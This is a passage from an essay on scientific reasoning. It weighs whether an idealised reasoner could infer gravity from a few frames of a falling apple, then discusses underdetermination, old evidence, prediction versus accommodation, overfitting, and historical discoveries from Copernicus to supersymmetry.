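Dividing the force by an apple's mass of 0.1 kg gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². In ten seconds each apple would move ½ × 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ × 10² metres, or about 1.3 nanometres, and the apples would take about 30 hours to meet. titotal's figure for the acceleration is ten times too small, but this does not affect the argument. If a webcam picture shows a scene two metres high in 1,080 rows of pixels, 1.3 nanometres is less than a millionth of a pixel. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the gravitational attraction between the apples.

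Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between heavy balls in 1798, using a delicate balance built for the purpose. The balls weighed up to about 160 kg, and he enclosed the balance to keep out draughts. His experiment illustrates titotal's main point, that observations have to be "fit for purpose" and that no amount of intelligence can make up for data that do not contain the effect.

A reasoner might instead look for a change in the Earth's pull as the apple gets closer to it. Newton's law says that the pull varies as 1/*R*², where *R* is the distance from the Earth's centre, about 6.37 million metres. Over a fall of *h* = 2 metres, the pull increases by a fraction of:

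2*h*/*R* = 4 / 6,370,000 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁷

That is six parts in ten million. By the end of the fall, the apple is about 0.2 micrometres lower than it would be under a constant pull. This is roughly a ten-thousandth of a pixel, too small a difference to distinguish the two laws with a webcam. Newton could test his law because the Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple is, so the pull there should be 3,600 times weaker.

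Newton's and Einstein's theories are even closer. Their predictions for an apple falling near the Earth's surface differ by less than one part in a billion, a fraction of roughly *GM*/(*c*²*R*), where *M* and *R* are the Earth's mass and radius.

titotal lists other explanations that fit the same frames. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might simply accelerate when nothing stops them. The camera might also be in an accelerating spaceship. Einstein's equivalence principle makes this last possibility especially awkward for Yudkowsky, because it implies that no observation in a small enough room could rule the spaceship out. If general relativity is true, more frames of the apple would not help.

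### Having a theory and having reason to prefer it

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky says that the reasoner would have general relativity among its hypotheses. titotal acknowledges this reading but remarks that a monkey at a typewriter could write down Newton's equations without having deduced them. titotal argues against the stronger claim that the reasoner would consider Newton's theory highly probable after three frames, and general relativity fairly probable after a picture of an apple and a picture of grass.

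A standard rule of probability shows how far apart these claims are. For two theories A and B:

P(A given data) / P(B given data) = [P(data given A) / P(data given B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The first bracket compares how well the theories predict the data, and the last compares how probable they were before the data arrived. Newton's theory, Einstein's theory and the accelerating-spaceship theory predict the apple's motion equally well, to within a webcam's precision. The first bracket is therefore almost exactly 1 for any two of them, and the frames don't change how the three rank against each other. The frames do favor all three over theories in which apples hover.

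On the weak reading, Yudkowsky's claim is true, but it barely depends on the apple, because a Solomonoff reasoner has every programmable theory on its list before it observes anything. Yudkowsky argued earlier that evidence good enough to find a theory is nearly good enough to justify it. That argument does not help here, because it applies to someone who was led to the theory by the evidence, and a Solomonoff reasoner had the theory from the start.

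A better defence of Yudkowsky starts from the fact that apples and grass exist. Real apples depend on chemistry, and chemistry depends on deeper laws. A perfect reasoner might find that the simplest laws capable of producing apples include something like relativity. titotal answers that both pictures in the post were generated by software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. This shows that such pictures can exist without those laws, but not how a perfect reasoner would weigh the possibilities, which can't be checked because nobody can run Solomonoff induction.

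### Two systems with the same planets

The rival explanations of the apple are a case of underdetermination, in which two or more theories fit all the available evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They cannot have bought six oranges, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples.

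Astronomers faced a more serious case in the seventeenth century. In Copernicus's system, the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. In Brahe's (Tychonic) system, the Sun and Moon circle a resting Earth, while the other planets circle the Sun. If **E** is the Earth's position measured from the Sun and **P** is a planet's, an astronomer on the Earth sees the planet in the direction **P** − **E**. Brahe's system puts the Earth at zero, the Sun at −**E** and the planet at **P** − **E**, so the astronomer sees the planet in the same direction.

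The two systems therefore agree on the direction and distance of every planet on every date, so even observations as accurate as Brahe's could not show which was right. *Galileo, Ignoramus* (2021) recounts Kepler's comparison of the systems to two ways of drawing a circle, turning the compass on the paper or holding the compass still and turning the paper underneath it. Galileo's telescope showed that Venus goes round the Sun, which ruled out Ptolemy's system but was consistent with both of these.

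Only observations of the stars could distinguish the two systems, and at first they favoured the wrong one, as *How Marius Was Right and Galileo Was Wrong* (2009) explains. Nobody could detect parallax, the yearly shift in the stars that a moving Earth should cause. Copernicus answered that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible. But stars looked like small discs, both to the naked eye and through early telescopes, and the farther away a disc of a given apparent size is, the larger it must be. If a star looked as wide as the largest yearly shift astronomers could have missed, it would have to be at least as wide as the Earth's orbit.

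The Italian astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli considered this the strongest objection to Copernicus. *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth* (Graney, 2011) describes how Riccioli collected 49 arguments for a moving Earth and 77 against in 1651, dismissed most of them on both sides, and concluded that only the opponents had arguments without a good answer. He measured the discs of 21 stars and gave instructions so that others could repeat the work. Nobody then knew that the discs were an optical effect of small telescopes, which spread out the light. Riccioli reasoned well from a false assumption about what his telescope showed, and thinking harder about the planets would not have exposed the mistake.

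### How aberration counted against a resting Earth

Astronomers kept looking for parallax. *Seeing Earth's Orbit in the Stars* (Timberlake, 2012) describes how Robert Hooke built a telescope through the roof of his London rooms in 1669 and claimed to have found parallax from four observations. Few people believed him. In 1725 James Bradley and Samuel Molyneux set out to repeat the measurement on the same star, which led Bradley to discover aberration, the shift in a star's apparent position caused by the Earth's speed.

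Parallax depends on the Earth's position in its orbit and aberration on its direction of motion, so the two yearly patterns are three months out of step. Parallax is also smaller for more distant stars, but Bradley found the same maximum shift for bright and faint stars. He calculated from the size of this shift that light takes 8 minutes 12 seconds to reach us from the Sun, close to the modern figure of 8 minutes 19 seconds.

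*The History of Astrometry* (2012) calls this the first direct proof that the Earth moves through space, though "proof" is slightly too strong. In a passage that Weinstein quotes, Bradley noted that opponents could still object because he had found no parallax, and could escape his argument by denying that light takes time to travel. They could also have supposed that every star makes its own small yearly loop in step with the Sun, but they would have had no reason to expect such loops. A moving Earth and a finite speed of light predict their size, shape and timing. Bradley's measurements also showed that any parallax was too small for earlier instruments to have detected, which removed the old objection.

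Most astronomers had accepted that the Earth orbits the Sun before any of this. Timberlake notes that Newton's *Principia* of 1687 had already left little doubt about it, because Newton's theory of gravity could not explain how a massive Sun would circle a much lighter Earth. Existing evidence from several fields, combined in one theory, largely settled a question that the positions of the planets could not.

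### How general is the problem?

This history fits two points made by the philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin. Theories that make the same predictions about everything observable today may make different ones about what new instruments can observe. Even while their predictions match, one theory may have better support because it follows from a wider theory that has succeeded elsewhere. Lorentz's ether theory is harder to rule out because it makes the same predictions as special relativity for every possible measurement, so only its rival's support from a wider theory can count against it.

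Some philosophers think every theory has such rivals. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, calls this claim little more than speculation, based on too crude an account of how evidence works. Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, argues that anyone can construct a rival that fits the data collected so far, but that this fit does not make the rival equally well supported. For example, a law of gravity that matches Newton's until some future date and then differs would fit all our records, but nobody should take it seriously.

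The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that their evidence supported just as well as the theory they accepted. Physicists before Einstein, for example, had not thought of a theory in which gravity is the curvature of space and time, although almost everything they knew about gravity was compatible with it. Stanford infers that our present theories probably also have rivals that no one has thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the historical record gives only fallible support for this inference.

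If Stanford is right, a much better reasoner would often find more theories that fit the existing evidence, and so would have less reason than we do to be confident in any one of them. It could work out which observation would distinguish between them. Sometimes that observation would already be on record, as Mercury's orbit was for Einstein, but otherwise someone would have to make it.

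## Does fitting facts already known justify belief in a theory?

Astronomers had known for more than fifty years that Mercury's orbit turns faster than Newton's theory predicted when Einstein explained it in 1915. His calculation looked like strong evidence for general relativity, but a standard rule of probability seems to imply that it was no evidence. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this difficulty, now known as the problem of old evidence, in a 1980 book.

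### The problem of old evidence

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a theory T once someone has learned a fact E:

P(T given E) = P(E given T) × P(T) / P(E)

P(T), called the prior, is the theory's probability before we take the fact into account. By 1915 astronomers were certain about Mercury, so P(E) was 1. A fact that is already certain stays certain if we suppose the theory true, so P(E given T) was also 1. The rule then gives P(T given E) = P(T), which means Mercury's orbit doesn't make the theory any more probable. The same would apply to Brahe's observations as evidence for Kepler's ellipse. By this rule, existing evidence could be enough for scientists to propose a theory, but it could never justify the theory.

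Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion, so philosophers have looked for the mistake. Garber blamed the assumption that people know everything that follows from their beliefs. Einstein had his equations and knew the figure for Mercury, but until he did the calculation that November, he didn't know that the equations gave that figure. On Garber's account, learning this raised the theory's probability.

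Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, relaxed some of Garber's assumptions to cover theories that make a fact probable without strictly implying it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* objects that such extensions are either unsound or poorly motivated. A simpler limitation is that Garber explains only why Einstein became more confident in 1915. A student who learns the theory and its result for Mercury together never goes through that change, but Mercury's orbit is still evidence for the student.

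The other main answer is to ask how probable the fact would have been if nobody had known it. The philosopher Colin Howson proposed this in 1984, and Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, uses elements of both answers. Suppose that a physicist who has never heard of Mercury's drift gives general relativity a prior of 0.1. The physicist thinks that astronomers would observe a drift of about 43 arcseconds with probability 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.05 if it is false. Then:

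P(T given E) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 0.67

The theory goes from unlikely to twice as likely to be true as false. These numbers are only illustrative, and the 0.05 is the hardest to defend, because it depends on how Mercury might have moved under every theory except Einstein's. Someone who thought that hidden matter near the Sun could easily cause such a drift might choose 0.3, which would give Einstein's theory a probability of only 0.25.

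Jefferys (2007) thinks in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data* that Glymour made an elementary error. That may be too harsh, since people still disagree about how to choose the probabilities. But the second answer seems right for judging how well a theory is supported, and Garber's for explaining why someone changed their mind.

Neither answer deals with theories rigged to fit the facts. *Problem of Old Evidence*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical Dr. Bad whose theory has Mercury's orbit built into it. His theory and Einstein's make the orbit equally probable, so any difference in how credible they are has to come from their priors. One option is to give simpler theories higher priors, as Solomonoff induction does. Einstein's equations are too short for him to have hidden a figure for Mercury's orbit in them.

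### Is a prediction better evidence?

Many people would prefer to avoid the problem by trusting only predictions. Whewell and Mill disagreed about this, as they did about Kepler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes Whewell's view that any theory that predicted a surprising result must be true, because it could not have done so by chance. Mill thought such successes impressed only "the ignorant vulgar". The economist John Maynard Keynes later agreed that whether a theory came before or after the data makes no difference to its support. He suggested that people who propose a theory before they have the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason makes the theory more credible.

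The philosopher Ronald Giere argued that facts used to build a theory cannot support it, because they had no chance of refuting it. Howson gave a counterexample. An urn contains black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ticket and puts it back 1,000 times, and 300 of the draws are black. The hypothesis that about 30 percent of the tickets are black comes straight from these data, yet the data support it very well. They can do so because we already know how the draws work, and only the proportion is unknown.

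Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, took the opposite view, that correct predictions support a theory more than fitting known facts does. He compared two people. One watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results, and adds that the hundredth toss will be heads. The other writes down the same hundred results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Almost anyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. The chance of guessing all 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, so the second person very probably has a method that works.

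The philosopher Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. We then trust both people about equally, because we can see the pattern for ourselves. This suggests that a successful prediction matters most when we can't otherwise tell whether the theory is any good.

### What persuaded chemists to accept Mendeleev's table?

Maher also argued from the history of the periodic table. By his count, Mendeleev's 1871 table rested on 62 known elements, and the discovery of gallium and scandium raised the total only to 64. Yet Maher says that chemists went from doubting Mendeleev to expecting his third element, germanium, and that the Royal Society gave him its Davy Medal in 1882, before germanium was found. He concluded that the two new elements must have counted for more because Mendeleev had predicted them. The philosopher Peter Lipton wrote that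 these two predictions far outweighed the table's fit with sixty known elements.

The Royal Society awarded the medal jointly to Mendeleev and Lothar Meyer, who had essentially the same table but had not predicted any new elements. Scerri and Worrall found that the citation praises the "marvellous regularity" in the properties of known elements and doesn't mention the new ones. They also found little sign of the early scepticism. A German translation of Mendeleev's 1869 paper appeared at once, which was unusual for Russian science.

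The historian Stephen Brush had already searched the journals and textbooks of the period and found that references to the periodic law increased sharply after the discovery of gallium. He thought that chemists gave more credit for predicting an element than for fitting in a known one, "but not thirty-one times as much", which is the minimum ratio implied by Lipton's comparison of 62 known elements with two predicted ones. Brush ranked the fit with the known elements first among chemists' reasons for accepting the law, the corrected atomic weights second and the prediction of new elements third.

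Scerri and Worrall think that Brush's figures don't support even his limited claim for predictions. Of 197 journal articles from 1871 to 1890 that mention the periodic law, 132 don't mention the confirmed predictions. Of 244 textbooks from the same years, 76 mention the law, and 43 of those mention the predictions. But some of these works appeared before the discovery of gallium, and three-quarters of the textbooks from 1886 to 1890 that present the law mention the predictions. Leaving them out is also weak evidence about what an author believed, since a chemistry textbook is mostly about known elements.

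*Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table* agrees that the medal doesn't support Maher's argument, but still argues that predictions mattered. It counts the corrected atomic weights as predictions because nobody knew how the new measurements would come out. Mendeleev considered the correction to beryllium's atomic weight as important for the periodic law as the discovery of scandium. On this view, the successful predictions showed chemists that Mendeleev had been right to arrange all the elements by a single rule, even where it conflicted with accepted measurements.

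The answer may also differ between countries. Kragh (2011), in *The Periodic Table in a National Context*, found that Mendeleev's predictions were the main reason the table appealed to Danish chemists. Pulkkinen (2018), in *The Value of Completeness*, doubts that Mendeleev's case can settle the argument. Mendeleev based his predictions on a row of general oxide formulas, so he had to fit the known elements into the table first.

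The record seems to rule out the claim that two predictions outweighed all the other evidence, but it doesn't show that chemists gave each prediction no more weight than any other data point.

### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain why predictions might sometimes deserve extra weight. All measurements contain errors. A theory with enough adjustable numbers can overfit, which means it matches the errors as well as the real pattern, and it will then predict new measurements badly.

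The British scientist Harold Jeffreys discussed the simple example of falling bodies in 1939, according to *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*. An object dropped from rest, with no air resistance, falls 4.9*t*² metres in *t* seconds. Suppose someone measures the distance after each of the first four seconds and is wrong by 0.3 metres each time, alternately too high and too low. One student fits a law with one adjustable number, *at*². Another fits a law with four, *at* + *bt*² + *ct*³ + *dt*⁴. The table gives the distances in metres.

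| Time (seconds) | True distance | Measured | One-number law | Four-number law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 |
| 3 | 44.1 | 44.4 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| 4 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 78.3 | 78.1 |
| 5 | 122.5 | not measured | 122.3 | 113.5 |

The four-number law matches every measurement exactly, but its prediction of the fifth distance is off by 9 metres. The one-number law fits the measurements less well, but its prediction is off by 0.2 metres.

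The student need not wait for the fifth second to notice the problem. The Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how well a type of law will predict new data:

score = log P(data given the best-fitting law) − number of adjustable numbers

If the measurement errors are typically 0.3 metres and follow a bell curve, the one-number law scores −1.9 − 1 = −2.9 and the four-number law scores 0 − 4 = −4, leaving out a shared constant. The simpler law therefore has the higher score on the first four measurements alone.

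Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor proposed her theory after seeing part of the data and predicted the rest, while Annie Accommodator saw all of it before proposing hers. If we can see both theories and work out their scores, it doesn't matter who predicted what. If we can't, Penny's success is a reason to think she did not overfit, which we don't have for Annie.

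Mendeleev's estimate for the weight of the ether is a clear case of overfitting, but the concept of overfitting is harder to apply to his periodic table as a whole. *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table* points out that the table's only obvious adjustable parts were the places for the elements, and that it would have had just as many places if the data had been wrong.

Counting adjustable numbers doesn't always work either. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts new data well. Simple theories can also fit by chance if someone tries enough of them. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of a study that compared many features of infants' upbringing with their later behaviour and was almost bound to find some strong correlations by chance. Kepler's nested solids had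 a similar weakness.

### When a known fact is a real test

Worrall argues that a known fact supports a theory as much as a new observation would, provided the theorist did not need that fact to determine any part of the theory.

His standard example is the backward motion of the planets. Planets usually drift eastwards against the stars, but from time to time they stop and move backwards for a while. Ptolemy had to adjust the speeds of his circles to reproduce this. In Copernicus's system it happens automatically, because the Earth overtakes the outer planets and the inner planets overtake the Earth. Astronomers had watched these loops for many centuries, so they were equally old news for both theories, but they supported Copernicus much more than Ptolemy. (They did nothing to favour Copernicus over Brahe, whose planets also circle the Sun.)

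Mercury's orbit also passes Worrall's test, because Einstein had no number to adjust to fit it. He did check his draft theory against the orbit, and if he had tried hundreds of theories until one gave 43 arcseconds, the match would have meant very little. But he seems to have made the full calculation for only two theories, so I doubt this checking weakens the evidence much.

Le Verrier used the errors in Uranus's predicted position to work out Neptune's mass and orbit, so the fit with Uranus was a reason to believe in the planet only for someone who already trusted Newton's theory. Galle's later observation of Neptune supported both the planet's existence and Newton's theory.

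Some critics think Worrall is too strict. The standard model of particle physics has more than twenty numbers that physicists have to take from experiments, and it would be odd if those experiments didn't support it. Worrall can answer that its support comes from the other results it matches once those numbers are fixed.

There is some evidence that scientists judge theories in roughly the way Worrall recommends. When the French Academy of Sciences was judging Augustin-Jean Fresnel's wave theory of light for a prize in 1819, one of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, worked out that the theory implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disc, which seemed absurd. The spot turned out to be there. Worrall found that the judges' report gave this no more weight than Fresnel's explanation of the fringes at the edge of a shadow, which people had known about for decades. Brush similarly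 concluded that physicists assessing general relativity did not give the bending of starlight extra weight for being new.

Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that fitting a theory to known data can sometimes be better than predicting new data. One reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, is that nobody is likely to have manipulated the data to fit a theory that did not exist yet. Brahe, for example, could not have skewed his observations of Mars to fit Kepler's later theory of an elliptical orbit. By contrast, historians have had to consider whether Lecoq de Boisbaudran skewed his second figure for gallium's density to fit Mendeleev's prediction.

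### Believing a theory because nobody has found another

String theory describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, and physicists have worked on it for decades in the hope of uniting quantum mechanics with gravity. It has no experimental confirmation. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask whether there could be reason to believe such a theory anyway. The argument has three steps:

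1. Scientists have looked hard for an alternative to the theory and have not found one.
2. This is more likely to happen if few alternatives exist than if many do.
3. If few alternatives exist, the theory they already have is more likely to be correct.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose it is equally likely that a theory has few alternatives or many, and that the theory has a 0.5 chance of being correct in the first case and 0.05 in the second. Its overall probability is then 0.275. Suppose also that scientists would fail to find an alternative with probability 0.8 if there are few and 0.4 if there are many. After they fail, the probability that there are few is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or two-thirds. The theory's probability becomes:

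(2/3 × 0.5) + (1/3 × 0.05) = 0.35

The increase in the theory's probability depends heavily on how good scientists are at finding alternatives to it. If they would have a 0.75 probability of finding none even when many exist, the theory's probability rises only from 0.275 to about 0.28. Dawid and colleagues accept this, and write that the support may be substantial or "only a tiny little bit". They expect the amount of support to differ between string theory, palaeontology and detective stories.

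Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, considers this a serious problem for Dawid, who wants to use the argument to defend whole fields that have little or no data. Proving that the support is greater than zero does not show that it is large enough to matter. Van Basshuysen, in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof begs the question, because it could convince only people who already accept that theories can gain support without observations. The calculation above, for example, assumes the link between the number of alternatives and the truth of the theory.

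Dawid also argues, in *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, that string theory keeps producing unexpected predictions. No one has checked these predictions by experiment, so they can't support string theory the way Mercury's orbit supported Einstein's general relativity. They may still be a good reason for physicists to keep working on string theory.

A physicist in 1900 could have argued that there was probably no better theory of gravity than Newton's, because no serious replacement had appeared in more than two centuries. That conclusion would have been wrong, even though Newton's theory had far more observations behind it than string theory has.

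## How typical are discoveries made without new experiments?

People remember Kepler, Le Verrier, Mendeleev, Einstein and Dirac because they were right, so their successes cannot show how often reasoning from existing evidence works. Each also reasoned his way to something that was wrong or that nobody has found: Kepler's nested solids, Le Verrier's Vulcan, Mendeleev's coronium, Einstein's unified field theory and Dirac's magnetic monopole. To calculate a success rate, we would need a list of all the theories that competent people had worked out from existing evidence, drawn up before anyone knew which were correct, and nobody has one. Mendeleev named fifteen undiscovered elements, eight of which were real, and this comes close to such a list for one scientist. People have instead counted successful discoveries and how many of them began with reasoning.

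### Three counts

Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*, classified 761 major discoveries. These were all 533 that won a Nobel Prize in the sciences or economics between 1901 and 2022, and 228 others from books that list the hundred greatest scientists or discoveries. Krauss recorded from each discovery's main publication whether its authors had collected observations, run an experiment, or proposed and assessed an explanation. Observation appeared in 94 percent of the discoveries, hypothesis testing in 81 percent and experiment in 75 percent. About 46 discoveries, or 6 percent, used neither observation nor experiment.

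Neither the 25 percent without experiments nor the 6 percent without observations measures the share of discoveries made by reasoning over existing evidence. The 25 percent includes pulsars, which astronomers found with a new radio telescope, and the double helix of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick worked out with the help of X-ray images that Rosalind Franklin's laboratory had just made. Both discoveries needed new measurements, even if nobody ran an experiment in Krauss's sense. The 6 percent includes the Nash equilibrium, a concept in game theory, and Feynman diagrams, a way of organising calculations, which are hardly discoveries of something in the world. Krauss's categories also don't separate new observations from old ones, which is the distinction that matters for Kepler.

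Schindler (2025), in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, examined whether the observation or the correct idea came first in discoveries that won the physics Nobel Prize. He found 33 awards from 1972 to 2024 for discovering a new kind of thing or a new property. In 19 of them, someone observed the phenomenon before anyone understood it. In the other 14, or 42 percent, theorists had already predicted it. Physicists detected the Higgs boson, for example, in 2012, almost fifty years after it was predicted.

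Schindler counts the discoveries of quarks, the cosmic microwave background and the first planet around a Sun-like star as observation-first because the observers did not use the relevant theory, even though it already existed. If these three were counted as theory-first instead, theory-first discoveries would outnumber observation-first ones by 17 to 16.

Forty-two percent is a surprisingly large share, but it covers only celebrated physics and leaves out predictions that failed, since the committee gave no prizes for those. All 14 discoveries still needed a new observation, and the median wait for it was 38 years. Many of the "theory first" predictions also relied on earlier experiments, because they came from theories that physicists had built on decades of accelerator results.

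The physicist Freeman Dyson made a much rougher count. He thought new concepts had driven seven scientific revolutions in the past five hundred years: those of Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Einstein and Freud, and quantum mechanics. He counted about twenty driven by new tools, such as the telescope and X-ray diffraction, which reveals how atoms are arranged in a crystal. He thought new concepts explain old things in new ways, while new tools uncover things that then need explaining. He blamed Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* for persuading people that concepts drive all revolutions.

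Dyson did not list his twenty revolutions, and his categories overlap. Darwin had a new concept, but he also spent five years on the *Beagle* collecting specimens and making observations. The double helix is one of Dyson's main examples of a tool-driven revolution, yet Krauss counts it among the discoveries made without an experiment. Both descriptions are reasonable, because Watson and Crick reasoned from X-ray data that other people had collected.

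Krauss has since taken a position close to Dyson's. In *Discovery tools*, Krauss (2026) finds that 149 of the 533 Nobel discoveries were new methods or instruments, and argues that these, more than theories, make other discoveries possible. One example is the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who described discovery as "seeing what everybody has seen and thinking what nobody has thought", but whose isolation of vitamin C depended on recently invented laboratory techniques.

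That example works well against Szent-Györgyi, but the general argument is too strong. X-ray diffraction is on Krauss's list of the ten most productive tools, yet it began with reasoning. In 1912 Max von Laue realised that if X-rays were very short waves and crystals were regular rows of atoms, a crystal should scatter X-rays into a pattern. Two colleagues tested this and found the pattern.

### Discoveries that began with an observation

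The philosopher Ian Hacking thought there was no general answer to whether theory or experiment comes first. In *Experiment* (1983), a chapter of his book *Representing and Intervening*, he complained that philosophers constantly discussed theories and said almost nothing about experiments. According to Saunders's (1985) review of the book, also titled *Representing and Intervening*, Hacking held that a discovery might start from a hunch, a new technology, some tinkering, an unexpected result or a theory.

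X-rays are a clear case of an unexpected result. In November 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was passing electricity through a glass tube with most of the air pumped out. He had covered the tube in black card, but a fluorescent screen nearby began to glow. No theory of the time had led anyone to look for rays that pass through card and flesh. The rays did not contradict the physics of the day either, so a theorist who accepted everything then known would have had no reason to suspect they existed.

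Henri Becquerel found radioactivity a few months later by testing a wrong idea. He suspected that minerals which glow after exposure to sunlight also give off X-rays, so he put uranium salts on wrapped photographic plates and left them in the sun. The plates darkened, as he expected. Then Paris had several cloudy days, and he left some plates and salts in a drawer. When he developed those plates on 1 March 1896, they were just as dark, so sunlight was not the cause.

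Superconductivity differs slightly because physicists did have expectations. They disagreed about whether a metal's electrical resistance would fall gradually, level off or rise as the metal approached absolute zero. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes's laboratory in Leiden found that the resistance of mercury vanished abruptly at about 4 degrees above absolute zero, which matched none of these expectations. Schindler notes that a correct explanation took another 46 years. The evidence was available for decades, but many of the century's best theorists, including Einstein, failed to explain it.

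Hacking's own example was the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were using a sensitive radio antenna in New Jersey in 1964 and 1965 when they found a steady noise that came equally from every direction and corresponded to a temperature of about 3 degrees above absolute zero. They did not know what it was until they heard from a group at Princeton that had been thinking about radiation from the Big Bang. Franklin (1993), in *Experimental Questions*, quotes a 1979 book that reverses the story, with radio astronomers aiming a receiver at empty sky to find out "whether or not the theorists were correct".

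Hacking was right about Penzias and Wilson, but others had already reasoned towards their discovery. Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman predicted the cosmic microwave background in 1948, at about 5 degrees above absolute zero, but few people noticed, so a correct prediction can be published without helping anyone. Hacking's misquoted example is also a reason to be cautious about the evidence for theory-first discovery in general, since textbook writers tend to put the theory first, where it is easier to explain.

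### Kelvin's age of the Earth

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated the age of the Earth in *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862). Miners and well-diggers knew that the ground gets warmer with depth, by roughly 1 °F for every 50 feet. Kelvin assumed that the Earth had started as molten rock, had solidified, and had been losing heat through its surface ever since. As the outer layers cool, the rise in temperature with depth becomes more gradual, so its present value gives the time since the Earth solidified:

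*t* = *V*² / (π*κG*²)

Here *V* is the difference between the temperature of melting rock and that of the surface, *G* is the rise in temperature per foot, and *κ* measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. Kelvin took 7,000 °F for *V* and 1/50 °F per foot for *G*. From thermometers buried in rocks near Edinburgh he got a value for *κ* of about 400 square feet a year. This gives:

*t* = 7,000² × 50² / (π × 400) ≈ 98 million years

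Kelvin knew that his data were poor. He allowed for different melting temperatures and for rocks that conduct heat differently when hot, and concluded that the Earth was probably between 20 and 400 million years old. It is actually about 4.5 billion years old, more than eleven times his upper limit.

American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* argues that Kelvin's real mistake in calculating the Earth's age was to assume that heat moves through the interior only by conduction. He had good evidence that the Earth is more rigid than glass, so it seemed safe to treat it as a solid block. But rock that is rigid over hours can flow over millions of years, and the flow carries heat up from far below. People usually attribute his error to not knowing about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside, but adding the known radioactivity to his calculation does not correct it.

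John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, pointed out the weakness in print in 1895, the year before Becquerel's discovery. If heat moves easily through the deep interior, the whole interior can supply heat to the surface and keep the ground warm for billions of years. Perry needed no new measurements to see this. He failed to persuade Kelvin, and people later forgot his argument. Better reasoning could therefore have corrected part of Kelvin's error, even though it is the standard example of reasoning defeated by unknown physics.

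Kelvin's estimate for the Sun fits the usual story much better. He thought the Sun had probably shone on the Earth for less than 100 million years, because no energy source known in 1862 could have kept it hot for longer. The real source is nuclear fusion, and nobody could have worked that out before physicists knew that atoms have nuclei. Kelvin added that his limit would fail if there were sources of energy still unknown, but he didn't think this was likely.

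### Supersymmetry

Supersymmetry is a more recent disappointment, and the physicists involved had far better data than Kelvin. The theory, which dates from the 1970s, gives every known type of particle an undiscovered partner. Three arguments suggested that some of the partners would be light enough for the Large Hadron Collider to produce:

- In quantum theory, other particles contribute to the mass of the Higgs boson. Without new physics at fairly low energies, enormous contributions might have to cancel to about thirty decimal places. The partners would make them cancel automatically.
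- Precise measurements published around 1990 showed that the strengths of three of the forces of nature would become equal at a very high energy if the partners existed, and would narrowly miss if they did not.
- The lightest partner could account for dark matter, the unseen mass that astronomers infer from the motion of galaxies.

The first kind of argument had worked before. In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used it to estimate the charm quark's mass a few months before experimenters found the particle. But experimenters at the collider have found no supersymmetric partners since its main programme began in 2010. In simple versions of the theory, the gluon's partner must be at least about 18 times as heavy as the Higgs boson to have escaped detection.

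Supersymmetry could still be correct if the partners are heavier still, though heavier partners help less to explain the Higgs mass. The failure to find them so far shows that three seemingly independent clues and the agreement of a large part of a profession can point to something that isn't there, or at least isn't where people expected it. Physicists also produce many failed ideas for each success. In December 2015 the collider's two largest experiments reported a small excess of pairs of gamma rays, and theorists wrote around 500 papers to explain it. The excess disappeared the following summer when more data were added.

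### Why the successes come from physics and astronomy

In Krauss's data, about 90 percent of the major modern discoveries in chemistry and medicine used observation, experiment and hypothesis testing together, compared with 75 percent in physics and only 35 to 40 percent in astronomy and the social sciences. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because astronomers can't experiment on planets. But there are also reasons why reasoning from old records works better in astronomy than in medicine.

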